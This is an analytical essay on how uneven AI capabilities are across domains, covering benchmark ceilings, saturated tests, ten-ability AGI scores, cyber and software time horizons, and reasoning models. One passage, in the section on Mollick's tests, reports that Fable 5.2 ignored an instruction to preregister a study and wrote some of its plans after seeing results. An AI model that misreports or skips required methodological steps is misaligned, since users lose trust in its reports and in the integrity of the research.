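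Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even further, but its problems changed between the first and last results. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch's highest recorded score on the main FrontierMath set was then 19%, so switching to the new tier as the measure of advanced mathematics would have shown a drop of about 14 points. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, and Epoch declared the tier saturated that September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections alone can't explain such a large rise, but the 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test.

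Estimating difficulty statistically doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. An estimate of how far AI lags in a new domain could therefore start too high and fall as better scores come in.

### Ceilings below 100%

A benchmark's real ceiling is often lower than 100% because some questions have wrong answers or unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software and automated tests check the results. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the benchmark). At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported.

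That is about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be around 84%. It could be lower, because the audit didn't cover the problems that models usually passed. It could also be higher, because a model might write the particular solution that a faulty test accepts. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them produce that solution. So a strong model's score could be too low because of bad tests or too high because of memorisation, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

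FrontierMath had even more errors. Epoch's June 2026 update addressed problems in 42% of the benchmark's questions. Not every error makes a question impossible to answer, so the old ceiling could have been between 58% and 100%.

A false ceiling can make capabilities look more uneven or more convergent than they are. If a model has mastered two domains but scores on one test can't exceed 84%, it will seem to have a 16-point weakness in that domain however much it improves. If scores in the leading domain are stuck at 84% while scores in the other keep rising, the two domains will seem to converge.

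Converting scores to logits makes the ceiling problem worse. Suppose a model scores 80% and its successor scores 83%. If the ceiling is 100%, that is a gain of 0.2 logits. If the real ceiling is 84%, the first model got 80 of the 84 achievable points and the second got 83, so the gain is 1.4 logits, seven times as large.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) suggests that combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate of ability, even when the individual benchmarks are flawed. This is reasonable when the benchmarks' errors are unrelated. But ceilings all push strong models' scores in the same direction, so averaging more benchmarks doesn't cancel the error.

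### What the remedies cost

The most direct protection against benchmark turnover is a fixed battery, a set of benchmarks that researchers keep unchanged while they test successive models. But Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so we would now learn very little about the best models from a battery built in 2020.

A test battery stays useful longer if its questions range from very easy to very hard, but then only a few of them are near any one model's level. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that those are the most informative questions for that model. Researchers could choose different questions for each model from a large bank, but they would first need to estimate how difficult every question is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that these estimates may all change when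 the test-takers or the questions do.

Another option is to let benchmarks change but run old tests on new models and new tests on old models, so that the periods have tests in common. Researchers do this less often than they should. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found scores for only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Recent models often had no scores on the tests that early models took. Filling the gaps costs money and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. Some of the results would also be uninformative, since a model from 2020 would presumably score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4.

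Statisticians can also add a floor and a ceiling to the curve that connects ability to scores:

expected score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here g is the score from pure guessing, c is the highest achievable score, and the other terms are the same as in the ECI. Guessing is fairly easy to correct for, because GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so g is 25%. With that correction, GPQA Diamond's lead over FrontierMath is at least 4.5 logits for GPT-4o, 3.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 for GPT-5, which is still a steady decline.

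The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 92% for GPQA Diamond, and an impossible 104% for the programming test HumanEval. Small errors in the ceiling can change the results a lot. If the true ceiling in the example above were 85% instead of 84%, the successor's gain would be 1.0 logits instead of 1.4.

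Results on individual questions can help identify flawed questions that limit benchmark scores. The statistical model in *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) gives each question its own guessing rate and "feasibility", the highest success rate that even a very capable model can reach. Low feasibility can indicate an ambiguous question, but someone has to read the question to check. For many benchmarks, however, only the average score is public.

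Benchmark designers can prevent memorisation by keeping questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them. Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath private, and many of its errors went uncorrected until 2026. Some evidence suggests that tuning models to public benchmarks matters less than people fear, at least for overall trends. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI developers report with ones that they don't. Models came out only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the same scale.

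None of this stops researchers from choosing domains because models are bad at them. To prevent that, they need to choose the list of domains before they see any results. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its domains from research on human cognition. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 450*, Google DeepMind has proposed a similar list with ten dimensions, two of which combine others. But researchers still have to choose tests within each domain, and picking the hardest available test of memory, for example, will bias the result in the same way.

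### Which claims fail

The fall in J between the two Gemini models is not evidence of convergence, because AIME scores were too close to the ceiling to rise as much as visual reasoning scores. We therefore don't know how much mathematical ability improved or whether its gap with visual reasoning closed.

The apparent divergence between science and mathematics up to June 2025 is also not well supported, since it depends on GPT-4o's score at the floor. The later narrowing is better supported. Scores stayed at 85% on GPQA Diamond while rising from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, and correcting for guessing doesn't change the direction. But if the ceiling on GPQA Diamond is around 92%, the benchmark had little room left to show progress in science. The faulty questions in FrontierMath also make the size of the change less certain.

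Krakauer claims a different kind of divergence, in which benchmark scores become less correlated. On four benchmarks, a single general factor explained 92% of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a change. He also warns that saturation removes the differences between models that this kind of analysis relies on.

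Benchmark designers look for tasks that people find easy and models can't do. People often cite the tasks that each new benchmark exposes as evidence that jaggedness persists. Because designers went looking for them, these tasks show that some still existed when the benchmark came out, but not that jaggedness is stable or growing. If such tasks became much harder to find, that would be evidence of convergence, but launch scores don't measure how long the search took.

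Claims about progress on a single unchanged test are more secure. On ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, and neither a ceiling nor a change of test can explain that. Some of the gain may have come from developers working on this kind of task after the benchmark drew attention to it. The gain is also in only one weak area, which is not enough to show that the whole profile became smoother.

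## Which abilities lagged human level in 2020, and which lag now?

In 2020, language models were weakest at subjects that need calculation, such as chemistry, physics and algebra. By 2025, mathematics was one of their greatest strengths, and memory and vision were among the abilities where they lagged furthest behind people.

### GPT-3 across 57 subjects

The best baseline for 2020 is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, including high-school geography and professional accounting. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reported that GPT-3 averaged 43.9% when shown a few solved examples before each question. Three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing.

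GPT-3 scored highest in US foreign policy, at 69%, and lowest in college chemistry, at 26% (Synced, 2020). It was below expert level in all 57 subjects. It did badly on "highly procedural problems", according to VentureBeat's *Researchers find cutting edge language models fall short in basic reasoning*. It was also poor at predicting what people would approve or disapprove of.

The 43-point gap between GPT-3's best and worst subjects probably understates how uneven its abilities were, because random guessing would get about a quarter of the chemistry questions right.

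### The same subjects after GPT-3

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), who built MMLU, keep an online table of later results by subject group, including those for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

| MMLU score | GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher (2021) | Chinchilla (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 50.4% | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| Other subjects | 48.8% | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| Humanities | 40.8% | 56.2% | 63.6% |
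| Science, technology and mathematics | 36.7% | 47.4% | 54.9% |
| Highest minus lowest | 13.7 points | 24.5 points | 24.4 points |

The profile became more uneven between GPT-3 and Gopher and then stayed about the same. Correcting for guessing and converting to logits gives gaps of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.4, so the result doesn't depend on measuring in percentage points.

Single subjects diverged much more. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper from Meta, reports that scores in college biology rose from 45.0% for GPT-3 to 79.9% for Chinchilla, while scores in college mathematics fell from 34.5% to 32.0%. The mathematics test is short, so a drop of 2.5 points means little, but the scores showed no improvement after two years of progress.

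*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, also gives expert scores for some subjects. Gopher was 9 points behind experts in US foreign policy, 11 in high-school government and 13 in high-school geography. In high-school chemistry it was 42 points behind, scoring 47.8% against the experts' 90%.

By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed the experts in at least one of these subjects. It scored 98.4% in high-school government, where the expert figure was 95%, and 76.6% in professional accounting, according to *MMLU-SR* (2024). Its best and worst subjects were therefore at least 22 points apart, a gap that may well be smaller than GPT-3's 43. But a score of 98.4% can hardly rise, so MMLU no longer measured how far ahead the strongest subjects were.

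### A score for ten abilities

The broadest comparison of AI with people comes from a paper that Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the MMLU paper, published with 32 colleagues in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by studying which test results tend to go together in people.

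Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which the team divides among narrower skills. In long-term memory retrieval, for example, a model can earn 6 points for producing ideas and names fluently and 4 for not making facts up. The team describes each skill with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and a person judges whether the model has the skill, using the best tests available at the time. Full marks require mastery of every skill on the list, which the average adult would not have.

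This is how the two models scored, as a percentage of the points available for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
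| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 27% | 57% |
| Standard deviation (arithmetic from the ten scores) | 26.9 points | 31.3 points |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, two of them because the version the team assessed could neither see nor hear. GPT-5 scored zero on only one ability, though it also scored zero on many narrower skills. It earned full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgment. It could recognise many images but scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes picturing how a shape looks when rotated. Neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

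The remaining score of zero is for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and still know it later, such as the name of someone you met yesterday. Developers partly work around this by giving a model long stretches of earlier text to reread. Hendrycks's team calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and thinks this one fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

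On these scores, GPT-5 is more uneven than GPT-4. The standard deviation rose by 4.5 points, and the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 80 points to 100. But the whole increase comes from memory storage, which stayed at zero while most other abilities improved. Without that ability, the standard deviation is 26.7 points for GPT-4 and 26.2 for GPT-5.

Scores for newer models would help, but as of August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relied on those scores.

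### Does the list decide the answer?

The same November paper reproduces an older version of the psychological theory in which storing and retrieving long-term memories are a single ability. Hendrycks's team counts them separately. If we merge them and give both models 20% for the combined ability, the standard deviation rises from 26.6 points to 28.8, about half the increase found when they are counted separately, and the range is 80 points for both models.

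The list also omits six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, that were among the 16 broad abilities in the older version. Hendrycks's team excluded them because it wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. That is reasonable, but it removes the domains where AI might do worst. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes making sensorimotor ability half of the total. If GPT-5's 57% counted as its score on the cognitive half and it scored zero on the sensorimotor half, its total would be about 29%.

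Hendrycks's team gives every ability equal weight to reward breadth, and accepts that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the verdict on AI can be affected not only by the weights but also by how the team adapted human tests to machines and combined the results. The underlying psychological theory has an independent origin, so nobody can accuse the team of inventing it to get a particular verdict.

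Another objection concerns averaging. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average lets strength in one ability make up for a total lack of another. Fourati instead uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ( (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for each of n abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more; at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of all the scores multiplied together), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati calculates the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the scores.)

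These results can also be read as evidence of convergence. Under Fourati's stricter measure, GPT-4 keeps about a quarter of its original score and GPT-5 keeps about 40%, because GPT-5 has fewer zeros. So GPT-5 looks more balanced than GPT-4 by this measure, but less balanced by standard deviation.

It is hard to put much weight on Fourati's numbers, though, because they change so much with an arbitrary setting. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. GPT-5 scores 16% with that constant, but would score about 25% if the constant were a hundred times larger, which is still tiny.

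Hendrycks's team partly agrees with the criticism of averages. It warns that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total score.

### Answering questions and doing research

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, cited earlier for the contrast between olympiad mathematics and clock reading, has several more recent comparisons between AI and people. The trade magazine R&D World summarises those about science.

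Models have overtaken human experts on some tests of difficult questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Leading models also beat the average chemist on ChemBench, a chemistry test. But on MMMU, a test with questions about diagrams, charts, tables and equations, the best models were still 0.4 points behind the best human experts.

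They do much worse when asked to carry out research. On PaperArena, the best system, a team of AI agents, scored 38.8%, while experts with PhDs scored 83.5%. The best models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which requires them to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, and 33% on questions about Earth observation. The last two results have no human score for comparison.

AI is therefore above human level at answering science questions but below it at doing research. A single score for science would hide this gap, which matters more in practice than most gaps between subjects. Medicine may have the same problem. Of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

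Some gaps come from how a company has built its product. In a widely shared video, someone asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and got the answer "10 minutes and 12 seconds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and that a fix might take another year. A stopwatch function would close that gap without making the model more capable, although a more capable model might have replied that it couldn't tell the time.

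Most of these figures are from spring 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models. By then, models had clearly closed the gap with humans on GPQA and nearly closed it on MMMU. The gaps in clock reading and research remained, but may be smaller now.

### Errors that are harder to describe

In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, the business-school professor who co-wrote the consultant study, called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI". He thought they were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025). By June 2026, he reported improvement on every task he tried with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, he describes asking it for a map of travel times from various cities. Earlier models had not done even a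 halfway useful job of this, because it requires researching thousands of trips and making many small judgments.

Mollick tested the next version, Claude Fable 5.2, for One Useful Thing in November 2026. His standard for AGI was an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He concluded that the model "almost" met this standard, and that its unevenness no longer consisted of simple errors or hallucinations.

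One of Mollick's tasks was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed within minutes.

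Another task was to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper about it. The model estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long and unpublishable as it stood, because the model had responded to every criticism by adding analysis and never cut anything.

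These are faults of taste and judgment, and a test with right and wrong answers would miss most of them. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model or his own instructions. But Fable 5.2 also plainly failed to do something he asked. He had told it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. It kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had obtained results.

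Mollick's account is also informal evidence. He had early access, chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and no human expert did the same work for comparison. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it.

Mollick also wasn't looking for simple errors. His projects were long and open-ended, and a model could do well on all of them and still misread a clock. R&D World describes a February 2026 test by the company Opper in which 42 of 53 models recommended walking instead of driving to a car wash 50 meters away. Many of those models were weaker than Fable 5.2, so the result doesn't contradict Mollick. Finding out whether the newest models still make such errors would require repeating tests like Opper's on them.

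*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, tested two slightly older models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, more systematically. Both scored roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The two models had similar strengths and weaknesses. These scores are shares of the available marks and don't measure how the models compare with people.

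### When each ability reached human level

Except where marked "Not yet", each date below is one by which a model had passed the relevant human level, though this may have happened earlier. "Not yet" means the best available result was still below people's, and the date given is the date of that result. A model that passed experts had presumably passed average adults too.

| Ability | Average adults | Experts | Test and result |
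|---|---|---|---|
| High-school government | By mid-2024 | By mid-2024 | MMLU: 98.4%, experts 95% |
| Graduate-level science questions | By June 2025 | By June 2025 | GPQA: 85%, experts 81.2% |
| Contest mathematics | By July 2025 | Gold-medal level by July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad: 35 of 42 points |
| Reading and writing | By August 2025 | No comparison | Ten-ability framework: full marks |
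| Visual puzzles | By late 2025 | No comparison | ARC-AGI-1: Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average |
| Chemistry questions | By spring 2026 | By spring 2026 | ChemBench: better than the average chemist |
| Questions about charts and diagrams | No comparison | Almost, spring 2026 | MMMU: 0.4 points below the best experts |
| Research with scientific papers | No comparison | Not yet, spring 2026 | PaperArena: 38.8%, experts 83.5% |
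| Reading analog clocks | Not yet, spring 2026 | No comparison | ClockBench: about 50%, people about 90% |
| Household tasks (robots) | Not yet, spring 2026 | No comparison | 12% of real tasks completed; no measured human score |
| Long-term memory storage | Not yet, August 2025 | No comparison | Ten-ability framework: 0% |

The gap between models' strongest and weakest abilities has widened since 2020, at least up to GPT-5. GPT-3 was below experts in every MMLU subject. Models now beat experts at several kinds of questions, but their score for long-term memory storage was still zero in 2025. The ten-ability scores understate the widening, because a model gets full marks for mathematics whether it matches a well-educated adult or an olympiad medallist.

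But a wider range doesn't mean that most abilities have moved further apart. Vision and hearing went from nothing to partial competence, which brought them closer to general knowledge. The rise in the standard deviation between GPT-4 and GPT-5 also depends on one ability, memory storage. If a newer model scored 30% on memory storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else, the standard deviation would be 26.8 points, almost the same as GPT-4's.

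## Do lagging domains improve more slowly, or only start later?

Where researchers have measured rates of progress, lagging domains have mostly improved about as fast as leading ones, which suggests they are behind because they started later. But good measurements exist for only a few domains, and most of those are close to programming.

### How a lag behaves

Time horizons tend to grow exponentially, so their growth rates are easy to compare. Suppose the leading domain has a time horizon of 4 hours that doubles every four months, and the lagging domain has one of 15 minutes. The table shows what happens if the lagging domain's horizon also doubles every four months, and what happens if it doubles every six. The lag is how long ago the leading domain had the lagging domain's horizon.

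| | Now | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading domain | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours |
| Lagging domain, doubling every 4 months | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Its lag | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Lagging domain, doubling every 6 months | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Its lag | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |

When the doubling times are equal, the ratio between the horizons stays at 16. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the horizons, or 4 × log₂(16) = 16 months. The gap in hours grows to 240 in this case and to 252 in the slower one, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from that gap alone.

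When the doubling times differ, the lag changes by that difference each time the lagging domain doubles. Here the lag grows by two months every six months. If the lagging domain instead doubled every three months, the lag would shrink by one month per doubling and close in four years.

### Software and cybersecurity

METR's software series is the usual reference for time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, which fits a curve that predicts a model's success from the time people need for a task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

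For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. These people are new to the project, so METR thinks they take longer than someone doing the same work in their own job would. If every time were twice its true value, the horizon would be too, but the doubling time would still be correct. The doubling time would be wrong only if the percentage error changed with task length.

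METR (2026) found that the software horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports "similar exponential trends" in other domains, though the absolute horizons differ. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Differences that large are compatible with a constant lag. If one domain's horizon is a thousand times shorter than another's and both double every four months, the lag is about 40 months.

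Even "similar" trends could differ enough to matter over several years. Cybersecurity has the best data for checking this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Experts timed over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the others would take. AISI's series uses an 80% success rate, but METR says its own trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

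In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over roughly the same period. Compared with software, cybersecurity appears to be improving about half as fast under the November estimate and almost as fast under the February one.

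The remaining difference is too small to be sure of, since the cybersecurity estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out. Even if the estimates of 4.7 and 4.2 months were exactly right, cybersecurity would fall behind by only about another month each year.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested attack skills with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Both are longer than METR's and AISI's figures for software, so the study gives some support to the view that cybersecurity improves more slowly.

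Lyptus also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about three hours in cybersecurity. In software, METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Cybersecurity therefore reached three hours roughly three to six months after software did. Opus 4.6's software horizon of about 12 hours suggests a longer lag, since it is two doublings above three hours, or about eight months of progress at the software rate. Lyptus limited the models to two million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so a higher limit might shorten the lag.

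### The tests run out

This comparison stops in the spring of 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning in May, on the same day as its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

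Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI doesn't know whether they reflect a faster trend or an isolated jump, and would need longer tasks to find out. AISI also tests whether models can attack two simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, but two networks are too few to estimate a horizon.

### Tasks that are less like programming

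A time horizon works best where longer tasks are reliably harder for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, found only a loose connection between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for AI agents. Agents found 76.3% of the tasks that annotators rated hard for people hard too, but also 44.4% of those rated easy. Agents need to see what is on the screen and click in the right place, which can be difficult even in a short task. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use.

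A weak link between task length and success rate can also make a domain appear to progress faster than it does. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers a model's success rate by 10 percentage points in programming but by only 2 points in office work. If a new model does 5 points better on every task, its horizon grows by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) in programming and by two and a half doublings (a factor of 5.7) in office work. Measured in doublings, office work would seem to improve five times as fast, though success rates rose equally in both.

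The same problem occurs within software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If other domains follow this pattern, a domain with a horizon of a few minutes could double its horizon quickly without improving much, and its doubling time would make it appear to keep pace with software.

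*Think Fast* (2026) covers a wider range of questions, but models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across categories. At those rates, the fastest category's horizon would grow 22-fold over three years and the slowest's 7-fold, a substantial divergence. However, several categories contain few benchmarks, and *Think Fast* calls the differences noisy. One version of its estimate for all categories together, which includes longer, multi-step tasks, is 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612 days that easily contains the full range across categories.

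### Mathematics against software engineering

Mathematics doesn't have a comparable time-horizon series, but Epoch AI has domain-specific indices for both mathematics and software engineering. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to the same value on both indices, and does the same for GPT-5, so the indices can only show whether each domain has since kept up its own earlier pace.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gain since GPT-5 |
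|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 130 | 150 | 166 | 16 |
| Mathematics | 130 | 150 | 170 | 20 |
| Software engineering | 130 | 150 | 164 | 14 |

Epoch does not report the last column, which is simple arithmetic. The two intervals between models are similar, at nearly 14 and nearly 13 months. Mathematics gained as much in the second interval as in the first, while software engineering gained 30% less. The difference between the two domains grew from zero, which the scaling guarantees, to 6 points.

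That difference is uncertain. Epoch's general score for Claude Fable 5, a leading model from June 2026, has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either way. If Astra's two domain scores were equally precise and had unrelated errors, the 90% interval for their difference would be about 1 to 11 points. But domain scores are based on fewer benchmarks, so the true interval is probably wider and may include zero.

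Scores also change as Epoch updates its data and method. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Astra's general score at 169 in November, 3 points above the September figure. They also reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Astra's 164 may not have been the record in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models tend to do better in this domain than their general scores suggest. If a Claude model scored higher than Astra, the difference between the records in the two domains would be smaller than 6 points. The indices are only weak evidence that mathematics kept its pace better than software engineering did after GPT-5.

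### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train them heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, so we might expect them to speed up progress in mathematics and programming more than in other domains.

A new method could widen mathematics' lead over other domains either once or continuously. If it moves mathematics ahead by eight months' worth of progress and the old pace then resumes, the other domains end up eight months further behind and stay there. If it also makes mathematics improve twice as fast from then on, the other domains keep falling further behind.

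Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for both effects by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. It used the general index, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code. On the first three, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

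WeirdML showed no acceleration, although it is a programming test. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. If the training explanation is right, "programming" is too broad a category for this question, because progress sped up only in the kinds of programming that developers trained models for.

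None of the four measures isolates a domain outside mathematics and programming, so the test can't show whether progress sped up more in those two domains than in others. Benchmark scores that Epoch AI collected up to September 2025 allow a rough check. The table compares the best models with and without reasoning at the end of 2024, then the best models nine months later. The gains are differences between scores converted to logits.

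| | Best without reasoning, end of 2024 | Best reasoning model, end of 2024 | Best by September 2025 | Gain from reasoning | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 9% | 25% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 57% | 77% | 87% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Programming (Aider Polyglot) | 52% | 62% | 85% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Common sense (SimpleBench) | 41% | 42% | 62% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
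| Visual physics (VPCT) | 40% | 37% | 66% | −0.1 | 1.2 |

The initial jump was large in mathematics and science, modest in programming, and absent in common sense and visual physics. But over the next nine months, all five improved by broadly similar amounts. This fits the idea that common sense and visual physics started later.

It is still weak evidence about rates. A one-logit gain doesn't represent the same amount of progress on every benchmark, and the 2% score on FrontierMath is rounded and close to zero. Scores on VPCT, where models predict what will happen in simple physical scenes, stayed between about 30% and 45% until spring 2025, which may be little better than guessing. Nine months is also too short to establish a lasting rate of improvement.

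### Was it only reasoning?

Reasoning models started with a fairly small lead on Epoch's general index. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6 (90% interval 133.0 to 138.0), while the best model without reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7 (128.5 to 133.8). The 4-point difference equals about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

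The figure of 6 averages two very different years. The record for models without reasoning was 126.2 in March 2023, 126.5 in February 2024 and 137.6 in February 2025. It hardly moved in the first year and rose by 11 points in the second, not far below the reasoning models' 14. The 11-point rise is very uncertain, since the endpoints of the intervals allow anything from 6 to 17 points. Still, a separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the general index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

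Reasoning models probably account for much of the jump in mathematics and science. The evidence is weaker that they alone caused the lasting change in pace, because models without reasoning were also improving faster by then.

### Domains without a measured rate

Comparing doubling times across domains requires data on how long tasks take humans, which few benchmarks report. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that researchers need to collect these times for more benchmarks, because new benchmarks without them won't help. Until they do, most domains can't be placed on the same scale as software.

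A series that begins too late can also give a misleading rate of improvement. ARC-AGI-3 appeared only in March 2026, and the steep rise in its scores that year makes its puzzles look like one of the fastest-moving domains. Earlier models would presumably have scored close to zero, so a series that started in 2020 would show years without visible progress and then a sudden rise. The average rate depends heavily on how many of those years are included. This is less of a problem for METR's software series, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019.

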